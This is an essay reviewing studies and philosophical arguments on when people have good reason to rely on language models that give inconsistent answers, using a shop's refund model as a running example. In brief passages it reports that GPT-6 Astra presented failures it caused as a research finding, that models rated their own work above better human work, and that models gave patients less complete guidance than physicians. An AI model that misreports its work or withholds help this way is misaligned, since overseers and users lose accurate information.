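Someone who asks a language model a question usually sees one answer and so doesn't see how much the answers vary, whereas an operator at the milk plant can watch the flow change from moment to moment. The customer with the broken kettle sees a refusal and doesn't know that three runs out of five would have approved the refund. This inconsistency can't affect her trust unless she repeats the request or someone shows her the other answers.

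In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more than one answer. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three passages, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT and edited so that each named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Participants then took a three-question comprehension test and rated the AI's capacity.

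Conflicting passages lowered the AI's rating by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), a small effect. They also raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations once the analysis allowed for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. Some participants said that the conflict had made them stop and think. The gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three, some of whom went with the majority.

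The study also recorded how many participants abandoned their first answer for the one in the passages:

| What participants read | Began wrong, switched to the correct answer | Began right, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so it didn't make them better at telling good answers from bad. The groups were small, and the comprehension test asked about the main answer in the passages, so some participants may have reported what they had read rather than what they believed.

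In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each consider one question in three conditions: with a single answer from GPT-4, with ten answers, and with ten answers in which colors marked the similar passages. Neither trust scores nor ratings of how human the system seemed differed significantly between conditions. With so few participants, this result does not rule out a moderate effect.

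The interviews suggest that an average might hide the effect because people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of variation. One participant saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and decided that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the differing answers showed how much the model knew. For advice on work and life, one participant trusted the system more because ten answers were likely to include something to agree with.

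Agreement among the answers also reassured people. A participant who saw the same main answer ten times inferred that the model must be drawing on a reliable source. That inference could be wrong, as in the logic puzzle, where the task is to work out which of three women has an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in the researchers' example begin by naming a woman who can't have one, because she is the oldest in her family.

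A contradiction within a single answer is easier to see because it takes only one run to find. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. These people treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. In the main experiment, 308 participants answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they included an explanation, and whether they included links to sources.

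Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than when the explanation was consistent or when there was none. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, and increased reliance on right ones.

Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally in the models' responses rather than assigning them at random, so the contradictory explanations may also have been less convincing in other ways. The cue can also be absent when a model's decisions vary between runs. The refund model, for example, can give a coherent reason for refusing the kettle on one run and an equally coherent reason for approving it on the next.

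### Learning from an assistant's record

Someone who uses the same assistant repeatedly might learn from its record how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first two experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. During the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered, and the researchers recorded whether the participant gave in.

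Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who gave in during the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
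| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The figures for the third experiment are lower because its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, whereas in the first two it was one they were unsure about. The third experiment also assigned feedback at random, which rules out the possibility that the first two had simply recruited different kinds of people.

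Without feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had been right every time, and the difference was not significant. With feedback they learned, but not completely. In the first experiment, 61% still gave in to an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row.

Participants were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones. In the third experiment, among those who got no feedback, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and in 48% when it argued for a falsehood. These figures come from the first four conversations, where people were confident of their own answers. Participants could often resist a false claim, but without confirmation that they had been right to resist, they did not become warier of the assistant.

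The half-right and always-wrong advisers are the closest parallel to the random and constant faults at the milk plant. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other option. An adviser that is right half the time gives no information. A user who noticed the pattern would therefore prefer the always-wrong adviser and never accept its answers.

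After the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow each adviser in real life. On a seven-point scale, the always-wrong adviser got 2.5, the half-right one 3.9 and the always-right one 4.1. Participants knew that the half-right adviser made many more mistakes than the always-right one, but they were almost as willing to follow it. Their ratings seem to have depended on whether the adviser was sometimes right, not on whether its errors followed a pattern they could use.

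This comparison is a limited test of predictability because the two advisers differ in accuracy as well as steadiness. People gave in to them at different rates, 80% and 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Four conversations may also be too few to convince people that an adviser will keep being wrong. An operator who learns that a pump runs 10% fast can attribute the error to a physical fault, but people have little reason to expect an assistant to be wrong every time.

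The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers, again with feedback, and included 263 people who received advice. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of the people it advised if it had been right in all of the first four conversations and 55% if it had been right in only half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A good record therefore made GPT-5 much more persuasive but had little effect for human advisers. The researchers had not told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI.

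Participants also trusted GPT-5 highly at first, siding with it in 83% of the disagreements in their first conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to begin by trusting such an assistant and lose trust as they see it fail. An erratic model would benefit from this habit if people didn't notice its early errors.

In all four experiments, the researchers chose which answer the adviser would defend, so its errors were deliberate. An ordinary assistant's mistakes may be easier to spot, since nobody has told it to defend them. The experiments also didn't show participants an adviser answering the same question twice, so they tested how people respond to a record of right and wrong answers, not to inconsistency in the strict sense.

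### From tasks people have seen to tasks they have not

Even a complete and accurate record covers only past tasks, so users have to guess how a model will do on new ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes how people make this guess as a human generalization function, which maps what a person has seen a model get right or wrong to what that person expects from it elsewhere. For example, a manager who has watched the refund model settle a dispute over a damaged piano will probably expect it to settle one over a damaged kettle.

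Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, summarize that study as showing that people who see an AI system perform one task often cannot effectively update their predictions about another. They also cite Papenmeier and colleagues (2022), who found that people judged a predictive model less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy than if it failed on difficult ones. Raux and Dreyfuss (2025), whom they cite as well, found a similar effect on people's estimates of accuracy in *Human Learning about AI*.

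These judgments make sense if people assume that the same tasks are hard for a model as for a person. Someone who can't add two small numbers will also fail with large ones, so a mistake on an easy problem gives more reason for distrust than a mistake on a hard one. This assumption was wrong for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024, some of which added very long numbers correctly but made mistakes with short ones.

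Anthis and colleagues expected this effect to extend from people's estimates to their use of a tool. They reasoned that errors on easy tasks would make an AI tool seem less predictable and people less willing to pay for it. They recruited 577 American adults and showed each of them ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

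Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool drew the diagram correctly. A random draw set the price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents.

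More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents among people who had seen errors on easy tasks and 25 cents among those who had seen them on hard tasks. The estimated effect of task difficulty was about one cent and was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

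The bids also depended only weakly on competence. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, their bids should have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 with one error to 25 with five, but they fell by only six. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so those who saw the tool do well may have doubted that they could get the same results.

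Two findings point the other way. Errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did, according to a questionnaire given before and after the tasks. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy-task errors also bid less than those who saw five hard-task errors. This second result comes from an exploratory comparison of subgroups, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

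Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by separating two questions, whether a tool fails where people expect it to and whether people can easily see where it fails. A calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, since it does arithmetic very well and little else, but people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. In the experiment, both patterns of failure were easy to see because the tasks ran from simple to complex or the reverse, which grouped the failures together. Participants could therefore learn where a tool failed even if it failed on simple diagrams, which was odd.

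Both versions of the tool therefore resemble agent A, which always fails the same tasks. The experiment shows that people tolerate an unexpected pattern of failure, but it didn't test how they would react to failures with no pattern. Anthis and colleagues propose testing random errors next, and they predict that a lack of clarity would reduce use more than an unexpected pattern does. The average bid also can't show whether participants used what they had learned, for example by bidding high on complex diagrams and low on simple ones.

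### Trust and good reasons for it

The evidence that competence affects people's trust is stronger than the evidence that predictability does. People trust and use a system less after seeing it fail, whether it is a pump, a diagram tool or a chatbot. Support for a separate effect of predictability comes mostly from the older plant experiments, and the one replication did not clearly reproduce it. None of the experiments with language models compared two systems that had the same success rate and differed only in consistency, so we can't tell whether people would trust agent B less than agent A, or whether they would notice any difference.

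A better experiment of this kind would still not show that anyone's trust was warranted. Whether trust is warranted depends on how the system behaves and what the user knows about it, and a trust rating measures neither. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, about nine people in ten gave in to the adviser, whether it had been right always, half the time or never. Those track records could not all justify the same reliance, and nobody could have told from the participants' behavior alone which adviser they had.

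Distrust can be just as unreliable a guide. The operators in Muir and Moray's study lost trust over a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. They may have been wise to treat it as a warning of more serious faults, or they may have given up a good controller. Settling that would require data on how often such faults lead to serious ones, which a survey of the operators' attitudes cannot supply.

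People's trust could closely match a system's accuracy in the laboratory and still be misplaced elsewhere, because experimenters provide feedback that ordinary users seldom get. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, and that the results of advice about money, diet or careers may take years to appear. Other questions never get a definite answer.

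Even immediate feedback on single answers wouldn't show people how much the answers vary between runs. A customer who gets her refund and confirms that the policy entitled her to it still can't tell how often the model refuses the same claim.

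## When reliance on an erratic but capable system is justified

Whether someone has good reason to rely on a model that decides a shop's refunds depends on what they need from it. The shop needs most of a year's decisions to be right, while a customer returning a kettle needs that one decision to be right. A record of mostly correct decisions may therefore justify the shop's reliance on the model but not the customer's.

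### Trust in a particular contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) builds this difference into its definition of trust. Under this definition, a person trusts a model to keep a particular contract, explicit or implied, when they believe the model can keep it and accept the risk that it will not. The contract can concern accuracy, fairness, privacy or any other useful behavior. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, so it may be trustworthy for one contract and not for another. Naming the contract also avoids some confusion in a field where *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

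Suppose the shop considers two contracts. One requires at least 930 correct decisions on the next 1,000 requests. The other requires the same decision whenever the same request comes in again. If most requests deserve a refund, three models might compare as follows:

| Model | At least 930 right in 1,000 | Same request, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a mistake on a random 5% of runs | Kept more than 99% of the time | Broken for about 95 of every 1,000 requests run twice |
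| Always mishandles gift cards, which are 5% of requests | Kept more than 99% of the time | Always kept |
| Refuses every request | Broken | Always kept |

The model with random errors meets the accuracy contract but not the consistency contract, while the model that refuses everything meets only the consistency contract. Evidence that a model meets one contract is therefore not evidence that it meets the other.

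Jacovi and colleagues come close to making predictability a condition for trusting any single answer. They compare two models that are each right half the time on a two-way choice. One behaves randomly, and the other has a bias that an explanation can reveal, like a credit-scoring model that does better on some groups of people than on others. Users who know the pattern can tell which of the biased model's answers to accept, although its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, not trusting its general performance.

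That conclusion fits the customer better than the shop. Agent B's correct answers follow no such pattern, so no explanation could help a user pick them out. But the company that sends it invoices and books enough staff to correct the expected errors is not making a mistake. It trusts a contract about the total number of errors, which the scheme allows as readily as a contract about single answers.

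Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, an experimenter measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures again. If their trust stays the same, something else caused it, such as an attractive interface. So even a good model can attract unwarranted trust. By this test, the people who got no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had little warrant for trusting even the adviser that was always right, because they would have trusted a bad one about as readily.

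For Jacovi and colleagues, whether trust is warranted depends on what caused it, not on whether the trusted system then performs well, partly because they think chance matters less for machines than for people. A person who is able and willing to keep a promise may still catch a cold, but they regard an AI's capabilities as well defined. Sampling, however, makes a model's output partly a matter of chance. The refund model can approve the kettle claim, since it does so in three runs out of five, but it is unclear whether it is therefore capable of keeping a contract to approve valid claims. A contract to approve each valid claim at least 95% of the time removes this ambiguity, and the model breaks it on the kettle claim.

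### Whether running the model is enough

A user needs some access to a model to find out whether it will keep a contract. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust in it, even if nobody can see how it works. Shen divides access into four levels. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1 they can run it only to a limited extent, and at level 2 they can run it as often as they like on anything they choose. At level 3 they can also understand its inner workings.

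The argument for sufficiency is that a contract specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success, so someone at level 2 can run the model on those tasks and data, or on the closest available substitutes, and estimate how likely it is to succeed. They don't need to know anything about how the model works, just as doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

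Shen argues for necessity on the grounds that inspection alone becomes inadequate as models and contracts grow more complex. Drugs likewise need trials, not just a theory of why they should work. The paper's full title overstates the necessity claim, since Shen accepts that inspection can be enough for simple models and contracts.

Shen keeps ability and predictability as grounds for trusting a tool and drops benevolence and integrity, which apply only to moral agents. But Shen then assumes that an AI is a deterministic function, which always returns the same output for the same input, so consistency is automatic. To cover models that sample, Shen counts the random seed as part of the input. On this view, the refund model is consistent, because its five answers about the kettle came from five different inputs.

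The mathematics is correct, but it helps only someone who controls the seed. Shen acknowledges that a model becomes less deterministic for its users when it depends on random input they can't control, but argues that seeds and inputs can be controlled in practice. That is largely true for a developer who runs an open model on their own computer, but not for a customer or for most businesses that rent a model over the internet.

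Without control of the seed, the sufficiency argument still holds for contracts about rates, but testing requires more runs. A deterministic model needs only one run per request. For an erratic model, an estimate of how often it approves the kettle claim has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 100 runs, and reducing that to 3 points takes about 1,000 runs.

Compliance is harder to test when a contract allows no failures. A deterministic model that approves a claim once will always approve that claim. An erratic model could approve it 300 times in a row and still have a refusal rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would produce such a streak about 5% of the time.

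The argument fails for the next customer's answer. Unlimited testing could establish that the chance of approval is 60%, but it could not predict the next answer, which depends on a random draw that has not happened yet. Inspecting the model would not help either, because the draw happens in the decoder, outside the model.

Two other conditions limit who can use the sufficiency argument. Shen assumes that a model behaves the same way at any time and place, but an unannounced update can make earlier test results out of date. Shen also puts a researcher who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web app at level 1, where the argument does not apply.

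### Which process has to be reliable

Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, seems well suited to capable machines that nobody fully understands. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) extends the theory to computer simulations, so that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time.

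A believer does not need to know what makes the process behind a belief reliable. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes this idea, arguing that reliable processes alone cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates and that people must also be able to reflect on their reasons.

The criticism applies to the two shops that let the same model pay refunds, one after testing it and the other after a sales demonstration. We can't use reliabilism to judge the shops' beliefs until we choose how to describe the process that produced them. If the process is "believing this model", the two shops' beliefs are equally justified. If the second shop's process is "believing software that looked good in a demonstration", its beliefs probably aren't justified.

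A single event has no success rate, so reliabilism has to specify which type of process counts. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that this difficulty is fatal to the theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief that it is a maple can be described as vision, as judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Each description is accurate, but these types of process have very different success rates.

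Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an acceptable rule. It must be principled, with no case-by-case choices. It must give plausible verdicts. It must not rely on the quality of the believer's evidence, even under another name, since that would abandon reliabilism. They looked for such a rule in common sense, in science and in context, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak".

The refund model raises the same problem. Suppose a clerk accepts its decision on the kettle, and the shop has these records:

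| Description of the process | Correct decisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| This model on refund requests | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| This model on claims for broken goods | 384 of 400 | 96% |
| This model on claims that use the words "arrived broken" | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| This model on this exact message | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| This model on this message with this seed | All or none | 100% or 0% |

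All five descriptions fit the same run. If justification requires a 90% success rate, the clerk is justified under the two broadest descriptions but not under those that include the wording or the exact message. Adding the seed makes the description useless, because the process then counts as reliable whenever its answer is right, and "justified" means only "true".

These figures are only illustrative, and Conee and Feldman's examples concern human perception and reading. A post on the personal blog sotto voce applies the problem to language models. It lists possible processes behind a model's diagnosis of a software bug, ranging from AI in general to one model working on one type of error with one prompt. The post argues that the problem is worse for AI because the same model gives different results for vague and detailed prompts.

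The generality problem is a good reason to worry about models whose success depends heavily on the task or the wording, but not about every erratic model. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so every description that leaves out the seed gives the same 60%, and the choice of description hardly matters. The choice matters most for agent A, which is perfectly consistent. Its success rate is 60% over all tasks but either 100% or 0% on each one. The problem therefore grows with differences between tasks, not between runs of the same task.

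A sensible rule for deciding whether to act on an answer is to use the rate for the narrowest kind of case that the person can recognize beforehand and has enough results for. A clerk who has seen all the records should therefore go by the 60% rate for the narrower kind of case, though one who knows only the overall rate of 95% has some reason to go by that until they learn more.

Conee and Feldman would probably reject this rule as a defense of reliabilism, because it makes the right description depend on the believer's evidence. That objection doesn't apply to using the rule for decisions about reliance, since whether someone has good reasons to rely on a model already depends on their evidence.

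### Testing how far one answer holds

Sometimes there is no success rate to consult, because nobody can say for certain which answers were right. For such cases Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging a recommendation by how far its support extends when the circumstances change. They call this epistemic warrant and divide it into four categories. Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends a laptop:

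| Category | Where the recommendation has support |
|---|---|
| No Warrant | Not even for college students in general |
| Conditional Warrant | For college students in general, but not for some narrower group, such as art students |
| Basic Warrant | For every reasonable narrower group, but not for some broader or related one, such as high school students |
| Strong Warrant | For all of these groups |

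Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a four-tier set of tests called a "reliance certificate". Their software first runs the same question through the model ten more times. It then rewords the question without changing the decision, for example by swapping the options or having the model pick the worse one. Next it runs eight narrower versions of the question, and finally eight broader or related ones.

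A recommendation gets No Warrant if any repeat or rewrite reverses it. If it passes those tests but a narrower question reverses it, it gets Conditional Warrant. It gets Basic Warrant if only a broader or related question reverses it, and Strong Warrant if nothing does.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions that had no readily verifiable answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36, while Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B received No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15. Within each model family, the more capable models received stronger certificates.

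For six of the seven models, stronger certificates correlated with greater agreement among people who answered the same questions (rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.59). The certificates also revealed instability that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both reversed their choice when the software repeated the question.

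Another test used 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, each with an intended category. The certificates for GPT-5.6 Sol matched the intended category 60% of the time, and those for the weakest model 30%. Random guessing would match 25%. But whenever the experts had identified a better option and a model's recommendation was rated above No Warrant, the model had picked the experts' option.

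Vardi and Sedoc do not treat every reversal as a defect. When a model alternates between two nearly equal options, the user learns that there is little to choose between them. That makes sense for laptops and tablets, but less so for the kettle, because the refund policy has one right answer and the two refusals are errors.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it in all ten repeats. The software could repeat the question more often, but no number of repeats would expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

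Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything, and suggest that companies check whether a model's certificates are uniformly high before using it. This check would catch a model that never changes its answers, but not one with a single fixed misconception.

Agreement with people isn't conclusive, because people can be wrong too. They split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy efficient per person, while both Claude models in the study earned Strong Warrant for their answers. A correlation with human agreement can't show whether the models were more accurate than the people or were confidently repeating a mistake.

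### Recognizing limits in a particular case

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, also focus on single answers, but they ask what the system must offer its user in high-stakes work such as law, medicine and hiring. They argue that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognize the limits of its reliability in a specific case. A lawyer who relies on one answer needs to know about those limits, even if the source is usually reliable.

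They set three conditions in addition to accuracy. The first, epistemic humility, requires the system to signal its limits in a way users can act on, and to keep the warning even when a user asks for reassurance. The second, epistemic access, requires that users can inspect the basis of an answer and contest it. The third, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires the system not to discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. All three are necessary, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

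Karnatak and colleagues' main example of a failure of humility is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count this answer as a second failure, which a better-calibrated first answer would not necessarily have prevented. The example also shows that consistency is a limited safeguard, because ChatGPT's second answer agreed with its first and both were wrong.

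Another case involves variation that repeated runs would not reveal. The IatroBench benchmark presented the same clinical facts as either a patient's question or a physician's. Across the five models compared, the physician's version got more complete guidance. A patient who asked again might get the same incomplete answer each time and never learn that a physician would have been told more.

Karnatak and colleagues describe their framework as normative and not fully operational, so it does not specify how much humility is enough for a shop. The three conditions also don't all seem necessary in every case. A manager who has found by testing that the refund model fails only on gift cards has good reason to accept its other decisions, even if the model never expresses doubt, because the manager can tell from the records which decisions to question. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that they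 assess the whole deployment, including such records, but then meeting the humility condition would no longer show that the model recognizes its own limits.

If users must rely on the model to express uncertainty about its own answers, many current systems may fall short. In the Princeton airline tests, most models' stated confidence was little help in finding their mistakes. Warnings can also vary between runs, so a model might give one user a warning and maintain it throughout the conversation, then give the next user the same answer without one.

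Even a consistent warning helps only if users understand it. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system for professionals that at first drew on about 50 reports and declined to answer 40–70% of the time. Users thought this meant its ability was limited. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the system declined less than 10% of the time, and users could see a refusal as a sign that the evidence was insufficient.

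### Reasons that others can check

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, proposes requirements for AI agents that gather and produce knowledge without continuous supervision. Agents would have to demonstrate competence in each domain, against agreed thresholds, before wide deployment. They would also have to show intellectual virtues, such as honesty about what they don't know and a readiness to revise their conclusions. The third requirement is falsifiability. An agent should set out its evidence and reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

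Reliance on an erratic system can be justified if people can check its individual outputs, even when its average success rate and consistency wouldn't justify it. Suppose a clerk checks a refund decision against the policy clause and order date that the model cites, and finds that it is correct. The clerk then has a reason to accept that decision, even if another run might have gone the other way, but would still need to check the next one.

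Marchal and colleagues also propose infrastructure around the agents, including logs of their exchanges and secure credentials that identify the model's version. These credentials would help the shop tell whether its test results apply to the version now answering its customers.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may be a rationalization rather than a faithful account of how it reached its answer. This matters little to someone who can check the argument, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But it is a bigger problem for someone who uses the explanation to predict what the model will do next, because an erratic model can justify opposite decisions equally well.

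Explanations can also mislead users who don't check them. Marchal and colleagues note that people may ignore a complex explanation or, like the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, rely too much on a system merely because it offers one.

Marchal and colleagues call for temporal consistency, by which they mean that an agent should keep its knowledge accurate as facts change and not repeat information that newer evidence has superseded. An agent that always gives the same answer can fail this standard, for example by naming the previous pope on every run. Meeting it will sometimes require an agent to contradict what it said last month, so a user who gets two different answers needs to see their dates and sources to tell a correction from random variation.

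## Which grounds for reliance hold up in use

A clerk who can check a model's refund decision against the policy has good reason to accept it, however the model reached it. When checking is impossible or impractical, people rely on other grounds: the model's failure rate over many uses, agreement between its runs, its stated confidence, limits on the harm an error can do, or a company's responsibility for the result. Erratic behavior by the model weakens some of these grounds much more than others.

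### Checking the output

People can rely on a model whose output they check if the check catches most errors and takes less effort than doing the work by hand. The model's consistency then hardly matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a checker accepts only valid proofs. After 45 attempts, the model has a 90% chance of having produced a valid proof, and people don't have to read the failed attempts to find it.

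Mathematics came close to this ideal in 2026. In the programming language Lean, authors write a proof so explicitly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against fixed logical rules. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. A mathematician who wants to use the result doesn't need to know how many attempts failed or whether the same model would find the proof again.

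Lean can also catch errors that human readers have missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If someone writes a definition slightly wrong, the kernel will accept a flawless proof of a different theorem, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement. The kernel also can't detect inadequate credit for earlier work. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four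 dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

Few jobs have a checker as good as Lean. Programmers test their software, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Some of those changes may have needed only a missing requirement, not a correction, but most of the work still depended on someone who could tell what the model needed.

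In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task, and a person would have had to find and fix each mistake.

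Some of the mistakes were hard to see in the finished work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to suspect the token budget.

Newer models' work still needed checking. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November and none met its employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own work.

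Epoch has partly automated the making of basic charts because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Charts suit partial automation because a designer can usually see at a glance whether a simple one is acceptable.

### What checking costs

Whether to check every output depends on the stakes. Suppose a model completes 90% of a shop's tasks correctly. Checking a result costs $5, having a person redo a failed task costs $20, and an error that gets through costs $100. Assume for now that checks catch every error and that people make none.

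| Policy | Calculation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unchecked | 0.1 × $100 | $10 |
| Check everything, redo the failures | $5 + 0.1 × $20 | $7 |
| Send a known failing tenth straight to people | 0.1 × $20 | $2 |

Checking everything beats accepting everything here unless an error costs less than $70. The cost per task of unchecked use is a tenth of the cost of an error, which would then be less than $7.

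For any failure rate q, unchecked use is cheaper if

E < (cost of a check)/q + (cost of redoing a task)

At a 10% failure rate, the right side is $50 + $20, or the same $70. At 1% it is $520, and at 40% it is $32.50. A more competent model can therefore justify unchecked use at higher stakes, even if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. Competence is a sufficient ground on its own here, provided the user cares only about the average cost.

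If a checker misses a share m of the errors, checking everything costs $7 + $8m per task, because each missed error costs $100 instead of $20. Checking still costs less than unchecked use if the checker catches more than 62.5% of the errors. The operators of the simulated milk plant monitored the automation less once they trusted it, so checkers may find that rate hard to maintain when nine out of ten results are fine.

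The cheapest policy, at $2, works only if the shop can predict which tenth of tasks the model will fail, as it can if the model always mishandles gift cards and nothing else. A model that fails at random on 10% of tasks is equally competent, but the shop must then choose between the $7 and $10 policies.

Rabanser and colleagues draw a general rule from safety engineering that people should prefer a system whose failures they can foresee, even to one that fails less often but without any pattern. In the example, predictable failure saves as much money as removing four fifths of the errors, but enough competence can outweigh it. A model with random failures would match the $2 policy if it failed on only 2% of tasks, and below that rate it would be cheaper.

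### A known failure rate over many uses

A user who can't check each result, or doesn't need to, may rely on a model because its failure rate is known. The user needs a record of how the same version of the model did on similar tasks, and must be able to absorb individual failures. If both conditions hold, the user can rely on the model even when its behavior is erratic. If a model fails on 10% of tasks and the failures are independent, a company can expect about 80 to 120 failures in 1,000 tasks and set aside money and staff for them. The company that sends invoices to agent B relies on it this way.

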